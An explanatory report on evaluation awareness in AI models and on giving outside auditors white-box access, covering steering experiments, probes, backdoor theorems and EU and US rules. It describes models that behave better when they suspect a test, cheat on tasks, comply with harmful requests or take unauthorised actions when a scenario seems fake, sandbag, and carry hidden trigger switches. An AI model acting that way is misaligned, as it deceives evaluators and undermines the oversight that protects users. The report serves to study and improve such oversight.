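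Of these turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. Apollo Research divides the 7.6% into 6.5% unspoken and 0.8% spoken. The missing 0.3 points are probably turns with both kinds of evidence. These percentages are shares of the model's turns in simulated audits, so they don't measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

In one audit, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, and in its reasoning it discussed nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real. But the descriptions of its activations referred to the conversation as a safety evaluation.

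Later figures use other measures. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigating model with tools for reading activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the audited model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, the highest share among the recent Claude models compared.

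The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported a rate of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
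| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% | Turns in simulated audits with spoken awareness |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6.5% | Turns in the same audits with unspoken awareness |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.3% | Turns in real coding sessions with awareness in the activations |
| GPT-5.5 (one version) | 43% | Samples in Apollo Research's tests with spoken awareness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% | Samples in Apollo Research's tests with spoken awareness |
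| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | Audit transcripts in which awareness seems to shape a choice |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | Audit transcripts in which awareness seems to shape a choice |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | Audit transcripts in which awareness seems to shape a choice |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Audit transcripts in which awareness seems to shape a choice |

The rise from 32% to 43% is a fair comparison if the audits stayed much the same. Comparing 6.5% with 43% would be misleading, because a transcript contains many turns. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a 20-turn transcript would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.924^20) of showing it at least once. Most full audits of Mythos Preview also contained some unspoken awareness, although Anthropic thinks closing conversations that discussed testing openly partly caused this.

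The fall from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol could mean that the newer model recognises fewer tests, or that it recognises as many but writes about fewer of them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require reading the model's activations.

How often a model recognises a test also doesn't show how much that awareness changes its behaviour. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving almost no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect. The 43% figure comes from a judge's interpretation of readings, and producing it doesn't require intervening in the model. The white-box analysis in the Mythos 5.1 card likewise contains no steering experiment. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, Anthropic reported that the model's activations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had been modest so far.

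### Whether the readings pick up the style of a test

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six open models it examined. At the best layer, the probes ranked a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time. Some of that success could come from style, because tests tend to share features such as tidy instructions, invented company names and sudden moral dilemmas. A probe might respond to these features even in a model that did not recognize it was being tested.

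*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) concludes that smaller models respond more to the format of a prompt and larger ones more to the situation it describes. The researchers also checked their probes on test and deployment prompts that were not used to build the probes, which guards against a probe that has only learned the quirks of one set of prompts.

Anthropic tried to remove style from the comparison by writing pairs of prompts that described the same situation, only one of which said it was a test. The resulting probe for Mythos Preview was noisy and agreed only weakly with the autoencoder's descriptions, which is a reason for caution about both tools. Anthropic had more confidence in the cases that both flagged, including the uranium request.

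The best control used 465 real transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, with about 2,700 turns. The descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in only seven of those turns, so they don't report it indiscriminately. But coding conversations rarely include dangerous requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A sample of real requests for dangerous help would be a stricter and more useful control.

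### Whether steering changes more than the belief

Even if the pattern does represent a test, suppressing it may change more than the model's belief that it is being tested. The train patterns show that the increase in misconduct wasn't just the result of disturbing the activations, which answers part of the general objection to unnatural internal states. But they don't rule out that suppressing the test pattern also changed how the model treats suspicious requests, because tests have a lot in common with such requests and arriving trains don't.

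Anthropic raises the possibility that Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with a request from a real criminal. Suppressing this pattern by steering would then make the model less suspicious in general, and the steered result would overestimate how badly it behaves in deployment.

The results fit this explanation quite well. The increase was largest for misuse, where suspicion helps a model refuse. If Opus 4.6 had behaved well only because it thought it was being observed, blackmail and sabotage should also have increased, but neither did.

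The blackmail result is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because steering didn't fully remove the model's awareness of being tested, and a model that still recognises the test has no new reason to misbehave. Anthropic checked for unverbalised awareness by applying an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. Steering almost eliminated verbalised awareness and substantially reduced unverbalised awareness, but the unverbalised rate remained fairly high.

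The oracle's results may overstate how much recognition remained, because a single positive reading among the 50 was enough to flag a transcript. If the oracle were wrong about 2% of tokens, independently of one another, it would flag 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, of transcripts from a model that never recognized a test. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, the independent evaluator METR (2026) recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe arising from the model's misconduct was very low.

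*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* measured the side effect directly. Its researchers built a steering pattern from 16 pairs of prompts and tested it on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. Steering reduced spoken awareness of being tested from 14.0% to 11.0% and refusals from 31.0% to 23.1%. These are relative drops of 21% and 25%, so the steering affected refusal at least as much as its intended target. Changing selected units in the network instead reduced spoken awareness far more at a similar refusal rate. A steering experiment that reports more compliance with harmful requests should therefore also compare the effects on awareness and refusal.

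Steering can also have too little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a known marker much more often when the prompt resembles a test. Adding a sentence that said the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero. Such sentences worked better than steering the activations in the one case where researchers knew what successful suppression should look like.

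*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing test recognition in a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters hardly changed its bias towards preserving itself. Before this change, the model mentioned tests in only 0.8% of its answers, so there may have been little to suppress. When the researchers strengthened test recognition instead, mentions rose to 5.2% and the bias fell from 56.7% to 39.9%. Test recognition therefore did improve the model's answers, but it was apparently too rare to distort the original result.

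### Telling the model that it is in a test

A tester without access to internals can still make a model more aware of a test by announcing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a programming task designed to tempt models to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. By this measure, the newer model's honesty depends much more on whether it believes someone is testing its behaviour.

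peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers a single line and a single task. Another observation points the same way, though. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole set of traps, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. On an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated too. Someone who had seen only the results on the traps would have thought it unusually honest.

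In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, however, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than when making similar decisions in real use. The tests put a warning, restriction or obstacle in the way of an agent with a long task. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results, and giving it a false purpose substantially worsened them. The models that most often guessed the wrong purpose had the largest gaps between test and real use.

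A model that knows only that it is in a test has to guess whether the tester would reward it for finishing the task or for stopping at the warning. This may help explain the other experiments. peralice's line mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which reveals much of its purpose. The reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI inserted into o3 may have done the same, if it included thoughts about what the test was checking.

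Recognising a test can even make a model behave worse, because nothing seems to be at stake. Among transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, Anthropic found some where an early version of Mythos 5.1 apparently believed that the situation was fake and that the test was whether it would refuse, but complied anyway. In others, it took an unauthorised action under the same belief. There were also transcripts where it recognised a test, didn't mention it and behaved well. If suppressing recognition makes a model behave worse in some scenarios and better in others, the average change could be close to zero even though recognition affects behaviour in both, so testers should report results by scenario.

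Developers can also make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* uses real conversations with an earlier model, stripped of identifying details, to simulate how a new model would behave after release. This lowers q, the share of tests that the model recognises, without changing its activations, so it avoids the side effects of steering. It works best for situations that come up often. An opportunity to blackmail an executive hardly ever occurs in ordinary conversations, so testers still have to invent such scenarios, which are the ones models recognise most easily.

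## Should auditors be given white-box access?

Anthropic could suppress test recognition in its models because it holds their weights. An outside auditor with only a chat window could not have repeated the experiment. The argument for giving auditors deeper access depends on five claims:

1. Black-box tests miss some dangerous behaviour.
2. White-box tests find some of what black-box tests miss.
3. What they find bears on the harm the model could do in use.
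4. The company's own white-box tests are not a good enough substitute.
5. The leaks and costs that access brings are tolerable.

There is evidence for all five, but they hold much better for some models and tests than for others.

### What prompts cannot find

Casper and colleagues argue that because testers can't try every prompt, they choose the ones they think are relevant, and this choice can distort their conclusions. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Prompting also tests the whole product at once, so if a chat service declines a request, the tester can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't settle this, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

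Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how badly prompting can do in the worst case. The proof imagines a model with a hidden switch. While the switch is off, the model answers exactly as a safe model would. Few test inputs turn it on, but many inputs in real use do. A tester draws m test inputs at random and estimates from the answers how much harm the model will do in use. Whatever method the tester uses, the average error for either the safe model or the one with the switch will be at least

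(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Here ε is the share of test inputs that turn the switch on, δ is the share of inputs in real use that do, and L is how much more harm the model does when the switch is on, measured from 0 to 1. The last factor is the chance that none of the m test inputs turns the switch on.

Suppose one test input in 10,000 turns the switch on, half of all inputs in real use do, and the model is always harmful with the switch on and never with it off. After 1,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that the tester has seen nothing wrong, and the estimate of how often the model is harmful in real use will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average. More testing helps if inputs that turn the switch on are more common. If they make up one test input in 1,000, 2,996 random inputs give a 95% chance of including one. But a tester who has found nothing doesn't know whether such inputs are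 rare or don't exist.

Skilled testers don't draw prompts at random, so Srivastava also considers testers who choose each prompt based on earlier answers. This proof spreads the trigger so evenly over all possible inputs that every prompt has the same small chance of hitting it. But the trigger is then as rare in real use, on average, as it is in tests. With the numbers above, the guaranteed error falls to about 0.002 percentage points, so the theorem doesn't show that skilled testers would miss a large risk.

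The most worrying result uses cryptography. The switch now responds only to inputs containing a valid code, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Every input in real use could contain such a code, while a tester without the key would have practically no chance of finding one in any feasible number of attempts. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also assumes that the tester can't run the code check separately from the model, because doing so would let them make a working code.

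Somebody would have to build such a model deliberately and ensure that its users' inputs contained the codes. Srivastava acknowledges that the theorems concern worst-case models and don't imply that ordinary training produces them. The closest realistic case is a model that behaves well when it recognises a test, but the known examples don't do so consistently. OpenAI's o3, for example, still acted covertly in some tests after researchers had inserted reasoning about being tested. Black-box tests detect some of the misbehaviour in a model like that, though they may underestimate how often it happens.

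### What access to internals adds

Srivastava's theorem in favour of white-box testing is weaker than it looks. It assumes that the tester has a probe that detects the hidden switch better than chance, with known error rates, and also has a sample of inputs from real use. To estimate the risk to within e, with a probability of at most η of being further off, it is enough to have

m ≥ 18 / (γ²e²) × ln(12/η)

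inputs from real use and as many from tests. The probe's quality, γ, is its accuracy with the switch on plus its accuracy with the switch off, minus 1. For a probe that is right 90% of the time in both cases, an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 62,000 of each.

But a tester who has inputs from real use could give them to the model and grade the replies. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava's proof also uses, 738 inputs would give the same precision without a probe. The advantage in the theorem therefore comes from knowing how people will use the model, not from seeing inside it. A working probe also might not exist for the cryptographic model, since Srivastava notes that its switch would leave no telltale cluster in the activations or structure in the weights. The theorems are good evidence that prompting can't guarantee safety, but they hardly show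 that white-box testing can guarantee it.

Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access on more practical grounds. With access to gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to produce a harmful answer. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way on open models and then used on the closed ones. An auditor can also attack the activations directly, which makes some failures easier to trigger than they are through text. A model that withstands such attacks is therefore probably harder to defeat with prompts too. In 2024 the evidence for this came mostly from image models. Fine-tuning experiments by Che and colleagues later suggested something similar for language models that had undergone unlearning.

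Casper and colleagues illustrate diagnosis with a model that may flatter users by adapting to their politics. An auditor limited to prompts can collect examples of flattery or fail to find any. Access to activations also lets the auditor check whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it can't, the model probably isn't adapting to the difference. Auditors will rarely get such strong evidence, because activations tend to encode information from the input whether or not it affects the model's output, as Zhong and colleagues found with hidden decision rules.

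Fine-tuning has the best record, both at recovering unlearned knowledge and at eliciting abilities from sandbagging models. White-box tools have a mixed record at finding hidden aims, as the AuditBench results showed. White-box access is therefore much easier to justify for finding suppressed abilities than for finding hidden aims.

### Models that users can change

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model or remove its refusal direction, so a white-box test directly measures what users will be able to do. Auditors can run one without permission after release, but by then the company can't recall the weights, so auditors need access beforehand. The same applies to a closed model that customers can fine-tune through an interface. Charnock and colleagues cite a recommendation that auditors should be able to fine-tune any model that its users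 can.

For other closed models, the connection with risk is less direct. Suppose prompts get answers to 20% of dangerous requests and internal changes get answers to 85%. If t is the probability that someone steals the weights, the expected share that an attacker could get answered is

t × 85% + (1 − t) × 20%

With a 2% chance of theft, the share is 21.3%, barely more than the black-box score. If the weights are published, t is 1 and the share is 85%. The calculation is crude, partly because a thief could run the model without any monitoring and might do more harm with each answer. But it shows why the same white-box result can be decisive for an open model and nearly irrelevant for a closed one.

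Casper and colleagues reply that white-box audits are better at finding problems even in a system that users can only prompt. The 20% in the example is only what testers have managed so far, and a white-box result may predict what later prompts will achieve. But Che and colleagues found this connection mainly in models that had undergone unlearning, and the evidence for models trained to refuse is much weaker. An auditor who breaks a closed model using white-box methods still has to show that a prompt, theft of the weights or some natural situation could lead to the same behaviour.

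### Why the company's own tests may not be enough

A company could run all these tests itself and publish the results, but Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that commercial priorities and organisational biases often constrain internal reviews, and that outsiders bring different methods and find blind spots. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, argues that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company relied on for its own tests, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

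Apollo Research and AVERI want evaluators, at a minimum, to be able to fine-tune the model, access its raw reasoning and activations, and use the relevant tools and versions with fewer safeguards. Companies that steer their models to make them less likely to recognize tests should also let outsiders use the steered versions.

The demand for equal access is the most persuasive part, because it ties access to a claim that needs checking. If Anthropic offers steered results as evidence that a model is honest, an evaluator who can't steer the model can't confirm them. The company has also built the tool already, which makes it easier to share. But under this rule, outside evaluators get the least access when the company has done the least testing. Anthropic reported steering experiments for Mythos Preview but none in its white-box analysis of Mythos 5.1, so equal access alone might have given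 evaluators less access to the newer model. A fixed minimum that includes activations helps, though evaluators would also need permission to change the activations to steer the model themselves.

Black-box testers often can't rule out that test recognition materially affected their results. That is a good reason to want access to activations, but it doesn't make existing black-box results worthless. Apollo Research and AVERI go further and say that evaluators must assume test recognition is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The evidence doesn't support this. Steering left Opus 4.6's rates of blackmail and sabotage near zero, and Hsu and Arnesen found that telling six models they were in a test made no significant difference.

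### Why access may not produce evidence

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit. One advantage of black-box access is that the evidence clearly comes from the system under test. If a model gives bomb-making instructions in reply to a prompt, the company can't blame changes made by the auditor, as it could, perhaps correctly, if the auditor had fine-tuned the model first.

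Black-box tests also don't expose trade secrets. Auditors can apply the same test to different systems and repeat it when the company changes how it trains them. The tests are also cheaper, so auditors can run them continually. For overseeing many ordinary products, these are considerable advantages over a custom study of one model's internals.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test in which the starting assumption acts as a legal presumption. Suppose a regulator presumes that a model complies with at least 1% of a class of dangerous requests, and the company has to disprove it. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 299 refusals in a row would be 0.99^299, or just under 5%, so 299 random requests without a failure would meet the usual 5% threshold. This test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but its conclusion covers only requests like those in the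 sample, not those of an attacker who searches for the one wording that works.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is not always sufficient. Black-box access can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and Cen and Alur suggest adding output probabilities or other information where the question requires it. But they think access to the entire training process is often unnecessary. Their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first appears, and mostly concerns what auditors should get by default.

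Another objection is that access does not guarantee useful evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make sure that outside evaluations produce useful results, which several leading AI companies had by then promised to allow. In the UK AI Security Institute's audit for sandbagging, for example, testers with probes and fine-tuning still misjudged three of the five models.

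Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make claims about this that are precise enough to confirm or refute. Talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may therefore be premature. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the figures should mean, but there is not yet any agreement on what activation pattern would show that a model is trustworthy.

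This objection is a reason not to rely too heavily on audits, but not a reason to refuse access, because researchers can hardly develop better methods for commercial models without working on them. It also means that access should come with other conditions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and for their payment not to depend on their findings. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements, their methods and the nature of their access. Without such conditions, an audit with deep access could be worse than a modest one, because the company could advertise the access while limiting what the auditors may report. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns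 that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

### What each arrangement measures and exposes

Charnock and colleagues describe how deeper access increases the risk of leaks. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. Activations and gradients reveal more, and an attacker may sometimes be able to use them to recover part of the weights. Auditors who fine-tune a model or study its filters also learn how to get around its safeguards, which would help criminals if the auditors' notes leaked. The table compares the main arrangements.

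| Arrangement | What an auditor can measure | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the released model | Behaviour as users encounter it | Very little that users can't already see |
| Helpful-only model | Dangerous abilities that refusals hide | A model that a malicious auditor could misuse |
| Output probabilities | How close the model came to other answers, with fewer samples | Clues to the model's size and design |
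| Fine-tuning through an interface | Hidden abilities, and how easily training undoes refusals | Methods for defeating the safeguards |
| Company's results before and after safeguards | Nothing directly, but the figures give a comparison for the auditor's own | Some details of hazards and internal tests |
| Remote white-box tools | Activations, steering and gradients, as far as the tools allow | Outputs that might help someone reconstruct the model |
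| White-box work at a secure site | The same, with more freedom to explore | Whatever the auditors see and remember |

An auditor can easily measure a helpful-only model's ability with prompts alone, but this doesn't show how well the released model's safeguards work. Fine-tuning through an interface can help assess both ability and safeguards, but only if the company turns off the filters it normally applies to customers' training data. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that leading companies could already offer unfiltered fine-tuning and output probabilities without serious security risks. They regarded full white-box access as more experimental and said that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on closed models.

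Reporting results before and after safeguards requires the least access. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why both figures are useful by comparing four models that were then current. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests for help with chemical weapons, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with less than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with less than 15%, but they had answered only 55% and 45% of the original questions correctly. o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o if we consider only knowledge, and as safe as Gemini if we consider only compliance. Together, the figures suggest that o1 was reasonably safe behind an interface but would have been dangerous if someone had stolen its weights.

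Bowen and colleagues had no versions of these models without safeguards, so they had to estimate knowledge from questions harmless enough for the released models to answer. They therefore want government institutes to have access to such versions. Published figures can't replace that access, because outsiders have to trust the company's testing. The figures also measure something closer to the safety gap than to the gap between black-box and white-box elicitation, and they provide no evidence about hidden aims. A company can offer a little more assurance without handing over its results. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

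### Secure tools and secure sites

Remote white-box tools keep the weights on the company's servers, but that isn't enough to protect them. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless, but that someone might be able to reconstruct the rest from the products of weights and activations. They conclude that the company needs a way to object to particular requests, and that somebody has to settle disputes over those objections.

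In another design, auditors get full access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and then submit the tests to run on the real model. This exposes less of the real model, but it suits standard tests better than open-ended investigation, in which auditors use each result to decide what to look at next.

Remote work brings its own dangers. Tlaie and Farrell list theft of the model or data and manipulation of the evaluation, and they include governments among the possible attackers. They recommend several layers of protection, including secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer that protect data even while programs are using it. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for very large models, and that secure enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

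Auditors can instead work on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site work the best format but not yet feasible. That judgment already looks dated, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site environment for four outside organisations.

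Auditors themselves could also leak information. Financial auditors face similar temptations, and their industry relies on confidentiality agreements, training and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's employees may be a greater danger than its auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them. But an evaluator who works for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. If a company already trusts many of its staff with similar access, a few auditors working at a secure site and subject to legal penalties probably add only modest risk.

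Time and expertise may be harder to supply. Companies have to assign experienced people to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 working days that European guidance treats as appropriate for most evaluations. In less than a week, auditors would have little chance to build probes, check them for false alarms and run controls. Giving them activations without more time could produce results that look more rigorous than they are.

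Cen and Alur point out that auditors also have limited budgets and technical knowledge. Tlaie and Farrell accept that much of the necessary infrastructure doesn't exist yet, but argue that waiting would allow poor practices to become established. They would begin with the most capable models and the riskiest uses, which seems a sensible use of scarce expert time.

### Different access for abilities and tendencies

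An auditor testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon wants to see its best performance. A helpful-only model, fine-tuning, good tools and several weeks will usually provide most of what the auditor needs. Reading activations adds less, because how the model represents an ability matters little if training can bring it out. The main exception is a model that might strategically underperform even during fine-tuning. Reading its activations or steering it could then be a useful check. For example, Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 on biology questions and found no sign of hidden ability.

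Alignment evaluations examine what a model tends to do, so they need the model that people will actually use. Apollo Research and AVERI suggest that versions with fewer safeguards could reveal a tendency to seek power or deceive. Such versions are doubtful evidence about the released model, because the training they lack may have changed its tendencies. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, since it can create the tendency that the auditor is looking for. Auditors can learn more by reading and editing the model's raw reasoning, and by studying its activations and steering it with proper controls. Realistic inputs are just as important, and a company's records of real use may improve an alignment test more than access to the model's weights would.

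Information about training can also matter more than access to the model's internals. For example, the investigation of Claude's unexpected Russian answers traced them to the training data. Some auditors may do better to examine the company's tests than the model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to test how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour.

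Even complete access to a finished model would not let auditors assess some of the most serious risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The model's chance of succeeding depends partly on whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs and on how staff respond to a warning, neither of which an auditor can learn from the weights.

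## What access auditors have in law and in practice

European, Californian and New York rules all require the developers of the most capable AI models to assess or report on how dangerous those models are. Only the European rules deal with access to a model's internals, and they leave companies a lot of discretion. What outside auditors can do therefore depends mostly on each company's agreement.

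### The European rules

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to evaluate their general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk of serious harm on a large scale) and to carry out and document adversarial tests on them. The article doesn't require an outsider to run these tests, and it doesn't mention activations or weights.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes into more detail. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

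Appendix 3.4 of the Code's safety chapter requires companies to give the teams that evaluate a model adequate access to it. This can include activations, gradients, output probabilities, the model's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model. The appendix qualifies this list with "as appropriate", so a company could reasonably decide that a test of chemistry knowledge doesn't need gradients. Because the appendix never makes access to internals compulsory, a company could also decide with less justification that none of its tests need gradients.

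Appendix 3.5 adds that qualified independent evaluators should test the model alongside the company's own staff. It refers back to Appendix 3.4 for what they may see, so on paper outsiders have a claim to the same kinds of access as insiders. The company also needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse their inputs and the model's outputs, which makes it harder to train the next model on their questions. A company can do without outside evaluators only if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

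A separate measure in the Code covers testing after release. It requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to the released model, its reasoning and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It doesn't list activations or gradients, so evaluators have a weaker claim to access a model's internals after release than before.

The European Commission has stronger access rights than any private auditor. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses. But it can use this power only when a company's own information is insufficient or when there are signs of systemic risk, so evaluators don't get routine access to every new model.

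### The American rules

The main duties in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and how they use third parties in those assessments. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

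The law requires companies to describe outside testing, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of testing or guarantee testers any particular kind of access. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A company could comply while giving outside testers only a chat window, as long as it described this accurately.

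New York's RAISE Act also doesn't give outside auditors a right to access activations, gradients or weights. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents quickly, and it creates a state office to oversee them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

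The US defence authorization act for 2026 directs the Defense Department to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing the AI models the department uses, covering matters such as performance, testing and security. The department could ask for access to a model's internals when it buys the model, but the act doesn't require companies to give independent auditors that access.

The difference between the European and American rules is easy to miss because a company can address both in one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the framework California requires and also covers the European Code. A reader who knows that a company has a compliant framework still doesn't know whether any outsider has examined the model's internals.

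### The September pledges

Before 2026, outside testers usually prompted a nearly finished model. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of abilities such as hacking and of tendencies such as deception. Several companies gave METR more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each shared its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about how the company monitored them. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

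In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities and proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies to check whether they were really slowing down. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), Amodei promised the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic would be able to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding for being unfavourable.

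OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. At the time, people in the field were still learning the details of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is not a law but whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

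"Employee-like" is a vague standard for white-box testing, since most employees of an AI company never read a model's activations or change its weights. Amodei's comparison with the risk teams is more useful, because an evaluator with those teams' access should be able to repeat Anthropic's steering experiments.

### What outside experts asked for

Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum answered with the open letter on minimum conditions. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The signatories ask for editorial control and for the same systems, data, tools and workspaces that an internal assessor has. They also ask for direct access to the company's board and protection from retaliation.

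The most detailed design is *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published on 21 September. Casper and Tlaie, who had argued separately for deeper outside access, are co-authors. The paper covers scope, ways of gathering information, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and what evaluators should do when a company ignores a serious problem.

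They recommend that companies start immediately with three subjects: how they monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. The first two concern the company's systems more than the model's internals, so an evaluator would mostly need logs, permissions and conversations with staff to assess them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers where that is more suitable. Because this standard doesn't list specific tools, evaluators' access would improve automatically if the company built better ones. Like the equal access that Apollo Research and AVERI demand, it gives outsiders little if the company rarely examines model internals itself. The paper also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed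 public reports at least every three months. Evaluators could then check whether a company had fixed a problem they had reported.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents can be useless to them. But he and the law professor Lilian Edwards worry that auditors who work alongside a company's staff will become reluctant to criticise it. These concerns conflict, since the staff best placed to explain a model are also the people the auditor might befriend. Continuous assessment, which GovAI's paper favours, would increase this risk unless the evaluators rotated.

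Test recognition is also a problem for evaluators who work inside the company. In August, Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they believed they were talking to. On average, models were slightly more cautious and reasoned at greater length when they believed they were talking to employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. An embedded evaluator who can read only the raw reasoning would therefore miss this recognition, and might need access to the model's activations to detect it.

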